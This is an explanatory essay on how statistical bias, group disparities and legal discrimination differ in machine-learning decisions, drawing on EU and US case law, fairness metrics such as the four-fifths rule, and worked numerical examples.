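# Statistical bias and discrimination in machine learning: why the link is hard to automate

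## What statistical bias and discrimination mean

Machine learning is a way of building a program from examples. A developer gives the computer past cases, and the computer finds which characteristics tend to go with which result. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and courts in parts of the United States use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Critics often call these systems biased, some meaning that they make statistical errors and others that they treat people unfairly.

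A British case from the 1980s illustrates all the parts of such a system. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a medical school that used a program to choose among its many applicants. The program learned from the files of earlier years, when staff had made the choices. Engineers call the details about each applicant in those files features, and the recorded outcome, here whether the staff had admitted the applicant, the label. From the features and labels, the program derived a selection method, which the school applied to new applicants to produce decisions. The staff had favoured men over women and marked down people with an immigrant background, and the program did the same because it copied their judgement well.

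### Three things called bias

In statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, meaning a procedure that produces an estimate from data. If θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate, then

Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂] is the expected estimate, the average that the procedure would give over many repetitions. When the difference is zero, statisticians call the estimator unbiased. An unbiased estimator can still miss badly every single time, so long as the misses cancel out.

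Bias in this sense is always relative to a target. Researchers who study COMPAS, the best-known program for predicting reoffending, use rearrest as the outcome because nobody can directly observe whether a released person commits another crime. Suppose 30 percent of a group reoffend and the police rearrest 20 percent of the group. A model that predicts 20 percent is unbiased as an estimate of rearrest but has a bias of minus 10 percentage points as an estimate of reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) traces the statistical bias in the COMPAS dataset to this choice of outcome.

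People also call data biased when the sample does not represent the population or the measurements are systematically off. A drug trial that enrols only men gives a skewed picture of how the drug works in people generally. Bias in police data can be worse because it can reinforce itself. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average amount of crime, to which the police pay extra attention. They register more crime there than elsewhere, the statistics then appear to justify sending more officers, and those officers register even more crime.

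The remaining use of "bias" refers to a gap between groups, also called a disparity. If a lender approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, the selection rates differ by 15 percentage points. Error rates can differ too. In a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, Angwin and colleagues found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to receive a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. An analyst measures a disparity by comparing groups with each other, whereas measuring an estimator's bias requires comparing an estimate with the truth.

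A 2018 diagram by Mitchell, Potash and Barocas, which Stoyanovich uses for teaching in *Responsible Data Science*, helps to distinguish statistical bias from discrimination. It shows three worlds: the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to data. Unrepresentative samples and measurement error separate the data from the actual world, and past injustice separates the actual world from the better one. A statistician can close the first gap completely without narrowing the second. Stoyanovich adds that developers may sometimes decide to introduce statistical bias on purpose to correct for the injustice.

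Researchers do not use "bias" and "discrimination" consistently. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for treating fairness, bias and discrimination as interchangeable. They define bias as a systematic and unfair tendency to disadvantage some people, which makes a moral judgment part of the definition. It is clearer to use "statistical bias" for systematic error in an estimate, a sample or a measurement, and "disparity" for a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is objectionable.

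### Discrimination in ethics

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has given one of the most influential accounts of discrimination. In one sense, to discriminate is just to differentiate between people in a way that harms some of them, and hardly anyone can avoid doing that. In another sense the word already means acting wrongly, so that asking whether discrimination is wrong becomes pointless. Lippert-Rasmussen (2006), in *Private Discrimination*, looks for something in between. X discriminates against Y, on this account, if three conditions hold:

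- X treats Y differently from Z, or from how X would treat Z.
- The difference is disadvantageous to Y, or X believes that it is.
- What suitably explains the difference is that Y and Z belong to different socially salient groups, or that X believes they do.

A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it matters to how people deal with one another across a wide range of settings. Groups defined by sex, race or religion are socially salient, while groups defined by green eyes or skill at making widgets are not. A widget manufacturer who rejects unskilled applicants therefore does not discriminate against them in this sense.

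Much depends on the words "suitably explains," as Lippert-Rasmussen shows with a thought experiment. Imagine that no man lives past seventy and no woman dies before a thousand. A hospital that can save only one patient always saves a man over a woman, because any woman has had, or will have, at least 930 years more than he will. Given two men or two women, it saves the younger. The disparity between the sexes could not be larger, yet Lippert-Rasmussen denies that this is sex discrimination, since the doctors attach no importance to sex as such. He would call it sex discrimination if male dominance sustained people's belief in the hospital's rule. An observer who had only the admission figures could not distinguish the two cases.

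His later definition, which Loi and Heitz (2022) quote in full in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, adds a condition. Either many acts of the relevant type must make the group worse off relative to others, or the act must spring from animosity or from a belief that the group is inferior. Loi and Heitz use this version to argue that the same fairness measure (a formula that turns decisions and group membership into a number) can be a requirement of fairness in one setting and not in another.

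Ferracioli's review of Lippert-Rasmussen's book *Born Free and Equal?* challenges this account with the example of a hiring committee chair who dislikes attached ear lobes and passes over the slightly better candidate for having them. People with attached ear lobes are not a socially salient group, yet the candidate seems to have a complaint of discrimination. Ferracioli also thinks the morally neutral definition strays too far from ordinary speech, since nobody would say that a reserved bus seat discriminates against the able-bodied. Lawyers can mostly ignore the ear-lobe case because statutes list the characteristics they protect. It is harder to ignore in machine learning, where a model may reject people for a combination of features that no one has named.

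There is wider agreement that discrimination is comparative, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* records some dissent. A person who would have treated everyone equally badly may have done something wrong, but has not discriminated. The encyclopedia's example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 United States ruling against segregated schools. The right comparison for Black pupils in Kansas was with white pupils there. It was irrelevant that Black South Africans under apartheid fared no better, because the relevant principle concerned what American states owe their own citizens.

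### Discrimination in law

Discrimination takes two main forms in EU law. Direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. To justify the rule, its defender must show that it serves a legitimate aim, that it is a suitable way to achieve that aim, and that nothing milder would do.

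In *Kalliri* (2017), the EU Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, considered a rule that could discriminate indirectly. The Greek police school required both men and women to be at least 1.70 m tall without shoes. Maria-Eleni Kalliri, who was 1.68 m tall, applied for the 2007–2008 year, and the local police station returned her application. The Court held that the rule was not direct discrimination because it treated both sexes identically. But the Greek court had found that far more women than men are shorter than 1.70 m, so the Court held that the rule put women at a disadvantage and needed a justification.

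Greece argued that police work requires certain physical attributes. The Court accepted the aim of an effective police force but doubted that a minimum height was the right way to achieve it. Directing traffic does not take much strength, and short people are not necessarily weak. Until 2003, Greece had set a lower minimum of 1.65 m for women. A test of physical ability would serve the same aim with less harm to women. The Court left the Greek judges to make the final decision on whether the requirement was justified.

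United States law draws a similar distinction in different terms. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. A claim of disparate treatment depends on whether discriminatory intent motivated the employer. A claim of disparate impact, which lawyers usually use when a computer made the decision, begins by showing that a neutral practice has unequal results. *PopResume* (2026), a study of automated résumé screening, notes that this step establishes that a disparity exists but not what caused it. According to *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019), the employer can then try to justify the practice, and the claimant can respond with a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business equally well.

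Computer scientists tend to treat disparate treatment and disparate impact as the American equivalents of direct and indirect discrimination in European law, but the terms only loosely match. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent, whereas direct discrimination requires no moral wrongdoing and so covers more cases. Xiang and Raji argue that, because a program has no intentions, it is questionable to label every use of a protected characteristic in a model "disparate treatment" under American law. Some American lawyers regard disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent, while Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that intent is irrelevant to an indirect discrimination claim in European human rights law.

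Direct and indirect discrimination also differ in the defences available. In the EU, an employer can defend an indirectly discriminatory rule with any good enough justification, but direct discrimination is lawful only under a short list of exceptions. Coverage is also uneven. For goods and services, Weerts and colleagues explain, the EU directives protect only sex and racial or ethnic origin. A bank whose system rejects many poor applicants may therefore produce a huge disparity by income without breaking any of the directives.

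### How the concepts come apart

Statistical bias can exist without any disparity. Say a model overstates every applicant's risk of default by exactly five percentage points. The bias is large, and it is the same for everybody. If the bank lends to the hundred safest applicants, the error changes nothing, because the order of the applicants stays the same. (It might matter if the bank used a fixed cut-off instead. A uniform error could then cost one group more loans, if more of its members sat just on the right side of the line.)

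Disparities can also be harmless, or even required. Some illnesses are more common in one sex, and a diagnostic system that flagged men and women at equal rates would be a bad one. Grazioso and colleagues use this example to argue that equal rates are not always desirable. The preamble to the EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services states that differences in medical care that result from physical differences between the sexes are not discrimination, because men and women are not in comparable situations.

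An employer can also discriminate without producing an overall disparity. For example, an employer might have two departments, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. The head of engineering hires 40 men and rejects every woman because she is a woman, while the head of customer service hires 40 women and rejects every man because he is a man. Across the firm, 40 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women are hired, so both selection rates are 20 percent. An auditor who looked only at the totals would miss that the firm had rejected 200 people because of their sex.

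Perhaps the least intuitive case is an accurate average that a company is forbidden by law to use. Women live longer than men on average, and insurers long priced life policies accordingly. The 2004 directive banned sex-based premiums and benefits but let member states keep them where sex was a determining risk factor, provided the supporting data were relevant, accurate and regularly updated. Belgium kept them for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law, and in 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012 (*Test-Achats*, C-236/09).

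The Council of the EU, which had adopted the directive, argued that men and women pose different risks and so are not in comparable situations. The Court answered that comparability depends on the directive's purpose, and the directive treated men and women as comparable. An exemption with no end date worked against that purpose. This ground is fairly narrow. It did not depend on whether the mortality tables were accurate, and it does not ban group statistics.

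Advocate General Kokott (2010), who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, had urged it to go further. She argued that how long people live depends heavily on their work, diet, drinking and exercise, and that insurers use sex as a substitute for these factors because it is easy to record. In her view, that convenience did not justify direct discrimination. She argued that a health insurer would not be allowed to set premiums by skin colour because skin cancer risk varies with it, and she saw no reason to protect people less against distinctions by sex. She also noted that the United States Supreme Court had rejected sex-based treatment in pension funds more than thirty years earlier. So where a rule explicitly names the characteristic, the transatlantic difference over intent may matter less than it first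 appears.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists have a name for what the insurers were doing. Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973 asked how groups could fare differently in a labour market where no employer disliked anyone. Their answer was imperfect information. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and has only a noisy signal, such as a test score. It then pays to take into account the average of the group that the applicant belongs to. In a simple version of the model, the best prediction for a person with score *y* from a group with average productivity μ is

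γy + (1 − γ)μ

where γ, between 0 and 1, expresses how reliable the test is. With γ = 0.5, two applicants who both score 80 get different predictions if their groups average 60 and 70. The first gets 70 and the second 75.

These predictions have no statistical bias, because their average for each group equals the group's true average productivity. But avoiding statistical bias can conflict with equal treatment. If the employer instead ignores group membership and pulls every score halfway towards the common average, which is 65 if the groups are of equal size, both applicants get 72.5. This removes the unequal treatment but introduces statistical bias, because the employer now overrates the lower group by 2.5 points on average and underrates the higher group by the same amount.

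In economists' models, a prejudiced employer has a taste for avoiding certain people and will give up profit to do so. Better information about an applicant doesn't change that taste, but it would change the mind of an employer who was relying only on group averages. Either employer may reject the same applicant. Statistical discrimination may also perpetuate itself, since people who expect employers to judge them by a low group average have less reason to invest in their skills, which keeps the average low.

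Philosophers disagree about whether and why this is wrong. A common objection is that it fails to treat people as individuals. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) reports the reply that this cannot be the main problem, since nobody seems to mind generalising about smokers. On one view it describes, the answer depends largely on who is misjudged and how many, weighed against the cost of judging more accurately. All machine learning generalises from groups of past cases to new ones, so an objection to generalising as such would apply to every system. An employer who puts sex into the formula risks a claim of direct discrimination, but leaving it out may still lead to a claim of indirect discrimination. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* makes the American version of that argument about COMPAS, that statistical discrimination can produce a disparate impact even when the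 data are representative.

### From a number to a finding

After an auditor measures a disparity, someone still has to settle at least six questions before anyone can call it discrimination. *Kalliri* is simple enough to show what each involves.

1. Which groups to compare. The Greek court could look at women and men in the whole population, or only at those who wanted to join the police.
2. How large a difference matters. "A much larger number" was enough in *Kalliri*, and the EU Court of Justice put no figure on it.
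3. Which measure to use, and whether to trust the recorded outcomes. A tape measure is hard to argue with. A record of arrests is not.
4. What to hold constant. Among men and women of the same height, the police school's rule produced no disparity whatever, so an analyst who held height constant would have made the case disappear.
5. Whether the disadvantage has the right kind of link to the protected characteristic. Height is at most a proxy for sex, a feature that carries information about it.
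6. Whether the rule has a justification, which in *Kalliri* came down to what police officers actually do all day.

A strong thesis is that the data do not determine any item on this list. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell hold something close to that view of EU law. They call the courts' case-by-case approach contextual equality and conclude that nobody can automate it. Weerts and colleagues warn that when developers ask what value of a fairness measure would make their system lawful, the answer will usually be some form of "it depends". The thesis could still be true of some items and false of others. For instance, better records might show how closely rearrest tracks reoffending. A legislature could also write a numerical threshold into a statute for a program to apply, though the threshold would then come from the legislature rather than the data.

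## Which groups to compare and how large a difference matters

The effect of the Greek height rule in *Kalliri* was easy to measure because women are shorter than men in practically any population a court might pick, and the difference is large enough that nobody needed to argue about the figure. The effects of screening software are rarely so clear. Someone has to decide whose outcomes to count and whether the gap between the groups is big enough to matter. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that EU law deliberately leaves both decisions to judges.

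The EU's main non-discrimination laws are directives, which set minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law. Their wording is general. A claimant must show a "particular disadvantage", for instance, but no directive attaches a percentage to that phrase. National courts decide what it means case by case, sometimes with guidance from the EU Court of Justice. Wachter and colleagues call this approach contextual equality and see it as a strength, because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm, on the history of the group that suffers it and on conditions in the country concerned. But they acknowledge that protection varies across Europe, that courts have used contradictory statistical tests, and that a company without clear guidance can choose whichever fairness measure makes its system look best.

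A claimant must first establish prima facie discrimination by offering enough evidence for the court to presume discrimination and require the defendant to answer. The evidence must indicate an actual or likely harm that significantly affects a protected group and does so disproportionately compared with others in a similar situation. The evidence does not have to be statistical. In *Schnorbus* (2000), a German rule gave preference to applicants who had done military service. Only men had to serve, so the EU Court of Justice accepted without any figures that the rule disadvantaged women. A program that searches a table of past decisions needs figures, and its result will depend on whom the table includes.

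### The reach of the rule

In EU law, the rule that the claimant challenges determines who belongs in the comparison, as the EU Court of Justice said in *Allonby* (2004). Debra Allonby taught part-time at an English college, which let her contract end and took her back through an agency. She asked to compare her pay with that of a man the college still employed. The Court refused because different organisations now set their pay. The comparison requires a single source, such as an employer or a legislature, that is responsible for the inequality and could correct it.

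Statistics must cover a wider population when the contested rule applies to more people. In *Voß* (2007), a part-time teacher in Berlin challenged civil servants' pay rate for extra hours. According to Wachter and colleagues, the Court rejected figures showing that women did most of the part-time work in Berlin, because the rule applied to all of Germany. In *Gerster* (1997), by contrast, figures for Bavaria alone were acceptable because the contested law covered only the Bavarian civil service.

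The reach of a rule is harder to define when a company recruits online. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a job that Amazon advertises. One could argue that the advert has global reach, so the comparison should use global statistics. One could also count only the people who applied, or only the applicants who met the minimum requirements.

An invented example shows how much the choice of groups to compare matters. Suppose an employer shows an online advert to 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and 1,000 of the men and 400 of the women apply. The women are more cautious about applying, so a larger share of the female applicants are qualified (320 of 400, compared with 500 of the 1,000 male applicants). The employer's software picks 50 men and 20 women for the job.

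| Population | Men | Women | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw the advert | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 400 | 5% | 5% | 1.00 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 320 | 10% | 6.25% | 0.63 |

The same 70 decisions look very unfair to women, perfectly even, or moderately unfair to women, depending on which groups are compared, and all the ratios are calculated correctly. An auditor who looked only at applicants, probably the easiest data to get, would see nothing wrong.

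*Allonby* helps a little. A claimant who objects to the wording of the advert has reason to count everyone who saw it, because the wording may have put women off applying. For a claimant who objects to the software, the natural population is the people whose applications it sorted. It is less clear whether that population should include unqualified applicants, whom the employer would have turned down anyway. Leaving them out seems sensible when the qualification is a surgeon's licence, but it would make no sense in *Kalliri*, where the qualification was the height rule that the claimant was challenging. An analyst therefore cannot restrict the comparison to qualified people without first judging whether the qualification is itself open to challenge.

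The comparison also depends on the date chosen. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU Court of Justice accepted that a court could assess a law as it stood when the legislature adopted it or when it affected the claimant, and left the choice to national judges. That choice can matter because part-time workers may be overwhelmingly women in one decade and less so in the next. The period chosen also matters for a hiring model that its developer retrains every month. One month's figures may be a fluke, while a year's average can obscure a version that was much worse than the rest.

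### Finding a comparator

Within the chosen population, the claimant needs a comparator, meaning a person or group in a similar situation whom the rule treats better. People rarely agree on who is in a similar situation. The EU Court of Justice has considered whether clinical therapists do work of equal value to pharmacists, whether part-time workers are comparable with full-time ones, and whether a same-sex civil partnership is comparable with a marriage. An employer's records may include job titles and working hours, but they do not show which of those differences should count.

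In *Maniero* (2018), a German foundation offered scholarships only to people who had passed the First State Law Examination, which law students take at German universities. Maniero, who had taken a law degree outside the EU, alleged indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. The Court required a "specific concrete comparison" between the people the condition favoured and those it disadvantaged. The disadvantaged group was everyone who had not passed the examination, and nothing in the file indicated that the condition disadvantaged one ethnic group more than others. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a customer seeking a car loan had to provide extra identification because of his country of birth. The Court also rejected that claim of ethnic discrimination, declining to treat country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity because a country does not have just one ethnic origin.

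A Swedish court had taken a more generous approach in a case about a job that required good Swedish. It accepted that the requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, without insisting that they belong to a particular ethnic group. The employer still won because the job justified the requirement.

Wachter and colleagues criticise the reasoning in *Maniero* and *Jyske Finans* because a court that looks for a single disadvantaged ethnicity will miss cases where the disadvantaged group mixes many ethnicities and the favoured group is almost entirely one. This objection is fairly strong for software. A developer who tests each minority separately against everyone else includes the other disadvantaged minorities in the comparison group, which lowers its average and makes the gap look smaller.

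Weerts and colleagues explain that under EU law, a claimant who alleges direct discrimination can construct a hypothetical comparator if no suitable real one exists. For example, an employer that has only ever employed women might still have paid a man more. Judges can infer this from what the employer said or did, but an auditor checking the log of pay decisions would find no man's salary to compare.

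### Combined characteristics

A system may disadvantage people with a particular combination of characteristics even when comparing groups by one characteristic at a time shows no difference. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply for jobs, and the employer hires 20, 40, 40 and 20 of them respectively. The selection rate is 30 percent for men and for women, and also for white and for Black applicants. Yet Black women are hired at half the rate of white women and Black men.

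The EU Court of Justice considered a claim of discrimination based on age and sexual orientation combined in *Parris* (2016). David Parris, a former employee of Trinity College Dublin, wanted his partner of 30 years to receive a survivor's pension. The pension scheme paid one only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Parris could not have met that condition because the law did not allow him to form a civil partnership before that age. The obstacle affected gay people above a certain age, since younger gay employees could still register in time and heterosexual employees of Parris's age had always been able to marry. The Court considered sexual orientation and age separately and found no discrimination on either ground. It held that the two together could not create discrimination that neither produced alone.

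Legal scholars have criticised the ruling for leaving people like Parris without protection. On its face, the ruling also lets an employer with the hiring figures above answer that there is no disparity by sex and none by race. Some member states' own laws provide more protection, although Wachter and colleagues knew of no successful case under those provisions when they wrote.

Computer scientists have tried to go further than *Parris*. Grazioso and colleagues describe work by Kearns and co-authors, who call the problem fairness gerrymandering and propose testing every combination of characteristics. But the groups become tiny. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and a yes-or-no record of disability make 120 combinations, so 1,200 applicants would leave an average of ten in each. Kearns and co-authors therefore give less weight to disparities in small groups. This limits chance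 findings, but it also gives the least weight to the smallest minorities, and whether that is acceptable is partly a moral question.

### How large a difference matters

The facts of *Seymour-Smith* come from a Court of Justice press release (1999). Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez started their jobs in the United Kingdom in February 1990 and lost them in May 1991. A tribunal refused to consider their complaints of unfair dismissal because British law protected only employees who had worked for their employer for at least two years. The women argued that fewer women than men could meet this condition. When the government introduced it in 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met it.

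A statistician can express that gap in several ways. The difference is 8.5 percentage points. For meeting the condition, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is

68.9 / 77.4 ≈ 0.89

so women were 11 percent less likely than men to qualify for protection. But 22.6 percent of men and 31.1 percent of women failed the condition, and that ratio is

31.1 / 22.6 ≈ 1.38

so women were 38 percent more likely to be left without protection. The two ratios describe the same people. They differ because the same 8.5 points are a small part of a large number and a large part of a small one. The effect becomes extreme when nearly everybody passes: if 99 percent of men and 98 percent of women get through a fraud check, the ratio for passing is 0.99, while women are twice as likely to fail.

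Lawyers in the British courts disagreed over this sort of choice in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, Ex Parte Seymour-Smith and Another*. According to the case summary, the government's lawyer compared the proportions of women and men who could comply and said that the women's had to be "considerably smaller". The applicants' lawyer proposed a different comparison. The Divisional Court sided with the government, and the Court of Appeal then allowed the women's appeal under the EU directive, according to a judgment on the case-law database BAILII.

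The EU Court of Justice said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not satisfy the condition with the same proportions for women, because a bare count of the people affected depends on how many men and women work. On their face, the figures did not appear to the Court to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women could qualify, but it said a smaller gap might be enough if it had been persistent and fairly constant over a long period. Wachter and colleagues overstate the ruling when they present it as a finding that there was no indirect discrimination, because its operative part, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, leaves it to the national court to verify whether the percentage is considerably smaller. When the case returned to the House of Lords in 2000, a majority found the gap large enough, largely because it had lasted for years.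 The government still won because the judges accepted its justification for the rule.

Other cases use a different measure, the share of women among the people whom a rule disadvantages. In *Gerster*, the Bavarian civil service gave some part-timers less credit for their years of service when considering them for promotion. Women made up 87 percent of the part-timers, and the Court found that the rule would be discriminatory unless Bavaria could justify it. *Rinner-Kühn* (1989) concerned a German law that denied sick pay to people who worked only a few hours a week, 89 percent of whom were women. In *Nolte* (1995), about people in minor part-time jobs, Advocate General Léger cited the 89 percent figure and said that 60 percent would "probably be quite insufficient".

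A group's share of the people disadvantaged and a ratio of rates are on different scales, so these cases cannot be read as setting a threshold somewhere between 60 and 87 percent. If half the British workforce had been female in 1985, women would have made up 31.1 / (31.1 + 22.6), or about 58 percent, of those who failed the two-year condition. That is below the figure that Léger doubted, yet the House of Lords later thought the case serious enough to require a justification.

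A group's share of the people disadvantaged is also a poor guide when a system rejects almost everybody. If 500 men and 500 women apply for ten jobs and the software picks ten men, women make up 500 of the 990 rejected applicants, or 50.5 percent. The result looks almost balanced by this measure, even though no woman got a job.

Judges have mostly described how large a difference must be in words rather than numbers. Wachter and colleagues collected phrases such as "far more", "considerably more" and "almost exclusively women" from the judgments. Courts also consider how badly each person is affected, though a slight harm to many people may count for more than a severe harm to a few. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU Court of Justice, has accepted weaker figures where a small minority was affected. In *D.H. and Others v the Czech Republic* (2007), Roma children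 made up between 50 and 90 percent of classes in special schools. Léger would have found 50 percent too low, but Roma were only about 2 percent of the Czech population.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four American federal agencies set a numerical threshold in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The agencies would generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. For example, if an employer hires half of the men who apply, it would need to hire at least 40 percent of the women who apply to meet the threshold.

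The agencies intended this as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to examine more closely. A ratio below 0.8 does not establish unlawful discrimination, and a higher ratio does not rule it out. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The result also depends on whether success or failure rates are compared. The rule uses success rates, and the *Seymour-Smith* figures pass with a ratio of 0.89. Dividing the lower failure rate by the higher gives 0.73, which is below the threshold.

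Programmers found the rule attractive because it is easy to code. Watkins, McKenna and Chen, in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), object that researchers took one small part of American discrimination law, named it the "disparate impact" metric and built it into popular fairness software. The software performs something like the first screening step of the legal test, often for lending or other decisions that the employment guidelines were never about. It leaves out the employer's justification and the search for alternatives, although the metric's name suggests that it carries out the whole test. Watkins and colleagues also object that a rough guide for investigators has become a standard that models are expected to meet. A developer who adjusts a model until the ratio reaches 0.8 may believe that it complies with the law.

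A fixed ratio also takes no account of how many people are involved. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and a firm hires five of the men and three of the women. The ratio is 0.6, well below four-fifths. But if the firm had drawn the eight names out of a hat, a gap of two or more would have turned up about 65 percent of the time. For larger groups, statisticians often use the approximation

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[ r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

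where r₁ and r₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and r is the selection rate for everyone together. If there is no underlying difference, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time. By convention, a result outside that range is statistically significant.

If a platform approves 50 percent of 100,000 men and 49 percent of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.98, which passes the four-fifths rule. But z is about 4.5, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries, so the disparity is almost certainly real. The formula doesn't measure practical significance, which is whether the disparity is big enough to matter. The gap of one percentage point amounts to 1,000 women, and how much it matters depends partly on whether they missed out on a mortgage or a discount voucher.

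*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes replacing them with hypothesis tests that adapt to group size. The method also calculates the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size, so an auditor can report that the data are insufficient instead of declaring the system fair. This is a real improvement, and a program can do all of it, but it only addresses whether a disparity could be due to chance, not whether it is large enough to matter in practice.

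### Two tests in European cases

Wachter and colleagues find two different tests at work in the European cases. Let D be the protected group's share of the disadvantaged people, such as rejected applicants, and A its share of the advantaged. The tests look for

- demographic disparity: D > A
- negative dominance: D > 50% > A

Demographic disparity is present whenever the protected group makes up a larger share of the losers than of the winners or, equivalently, has a lower selection rate than everybody else. Negative dominance is a stricter test, which requires the protected group to be a majority of the losers and a minority of the winners. Wachter and colleagues note that, in practice, courts have looked for the group to make up roughly 80 or 90 percent of the losers and have assumed that it is a minority of the winners.

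The tests coincide if the protected group is exactly half of the population. Let P be the group's share of the whole population and s the proportion of people who receive the advantage. Then

P = sA + (1 − s)D

P is a weighted average of A and D, so it lies between them. If P is 50 percent and D is greater than A, D must be above 50 percent and A below it. The early European cases were mostly about women, who are roughly half of the population, so judges had little reason to notice which test they were using.

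Wachter and colleagues use two imaginary companies to show what goes wrong with smaller groups. Company A has 55 women and 55 men, and company B has 100 white employees and ten Black employees. Each makes a decision that disadvantages everyone in the protected group, which is women in company A and Black employees in company B. They compare how many other employees each company must disadvantage before its decision passes.

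Company A would have to disadvantage all 55 men to pass either test. Equal treatment requires it, and women remain a majority of the disadvantaged until the last man is included. Company B would have to disadvantage all 100 white employees to avoid demographic disparity, but only ten of them to avoid negative dominance, because Black employees would then be half of the disadvantaged rather than a majority. The company would pass this second test even though every Black employee was disadvantaged and 90 percent of white employees were not.

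In an example from British case law, a firm that refuses to hire men with beards disadvantages Sikhs, whose religion requires men to leave their hair uncut. Wachter and colleagues use survey and census figures showing that 37 percent of men in the United Kingdom had some facial hair and 0.8 percent of people in England and Wales were Sikh. If 0.8 percent of men are Sikh and all of them have beards, then Sikhs make up 0.8 / 37, or about 2.2 percent, of the men the rule excludes (D) and none of the men it leaves eligible (A). (The paper gives 1.9 percent for D, apparently a slip.) Demographic disparity is clear because D is greater than A. Negative dominance would require D to exceed 50 percent, which is impossible for so small a group unless nearly all other men were clean-shaven.

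Minorities therefore get less protection under negative dominance because they are minorities. The test also allows a tactic that Wachter and colleagues call "divide and conquer". If 80 of 100 rejected applicants are women, a company could split them into 30 white, 25 Black and 25 Asian women and point out that none of these groups is a majority of those rejected.

The test for negative dominance can also miss disparities that affect large groups. Suppose a hospital has 240 female and 60 male nurses and promotes 60 of the women and 40 of the men, or a quarter of the women and two-thirds of the men. Women are 90 percent of those passed over, but they are also 60 percent of those promoted, so A is above 50 percent and there is no negative dominance.

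Wachter and colleagues urge courts to adopt demographic disparity as the standard for statistical evidence. They would also measure it separately among people who share some relevant attribute, which they call conditional demographic disparity. The case against negative dominance is convincing, but D > A is a very low threshold. If a firm with equal numbers of male and female applicants hires 50 men and 49 women, D is greater than A. Almost any real set of decisions will show some demographic disparity against one group or another, so a court that adopts the test must still decide how large a disparity calls for an explanation.

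A court can also disregard the comparison, as in *Bilka* (1986). A German department store excluded many part-timers from its pension scheme. It pointed out that women received 81.3 percent of the pensions but made up only 72 percent of the staff, which suggests that women did better than men overall. The Court still focused on the excluded part-timers, who were mostly women. That was defensible, because current staff and current pensioners are different people, and because generous pensions for some women do not help those the scheme excludes.

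### Missing data on protected characteristics

A test can compare groups only if somebody knows who belongs to them. A lender may have its customers' dates of birth but no record of their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Figures on these characteristics and on disability are often unavailable in Europe, partly because European data protection law restricts the collection of sensitive data. Wachter and colleagues trace this caution to how governments used such records in the Second World War.

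Claimants have even less access than companies. Galina Meister suspected that a German employer had rejected her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and she asked to see the file of the person it hired. In 2012, the EU Court of Justice held that she had no right to see it, but that a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that point to discrimination. People who deal with software may not even suspect discrimination. A job applicant can see who got promoted in an office, but hardly anyone knows which adverts a website showed to other people.

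The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin and health but, as Grazioso and colleagues point out, not sex or age. An auditor can therefore compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under the ordinary rules on personal data, but needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

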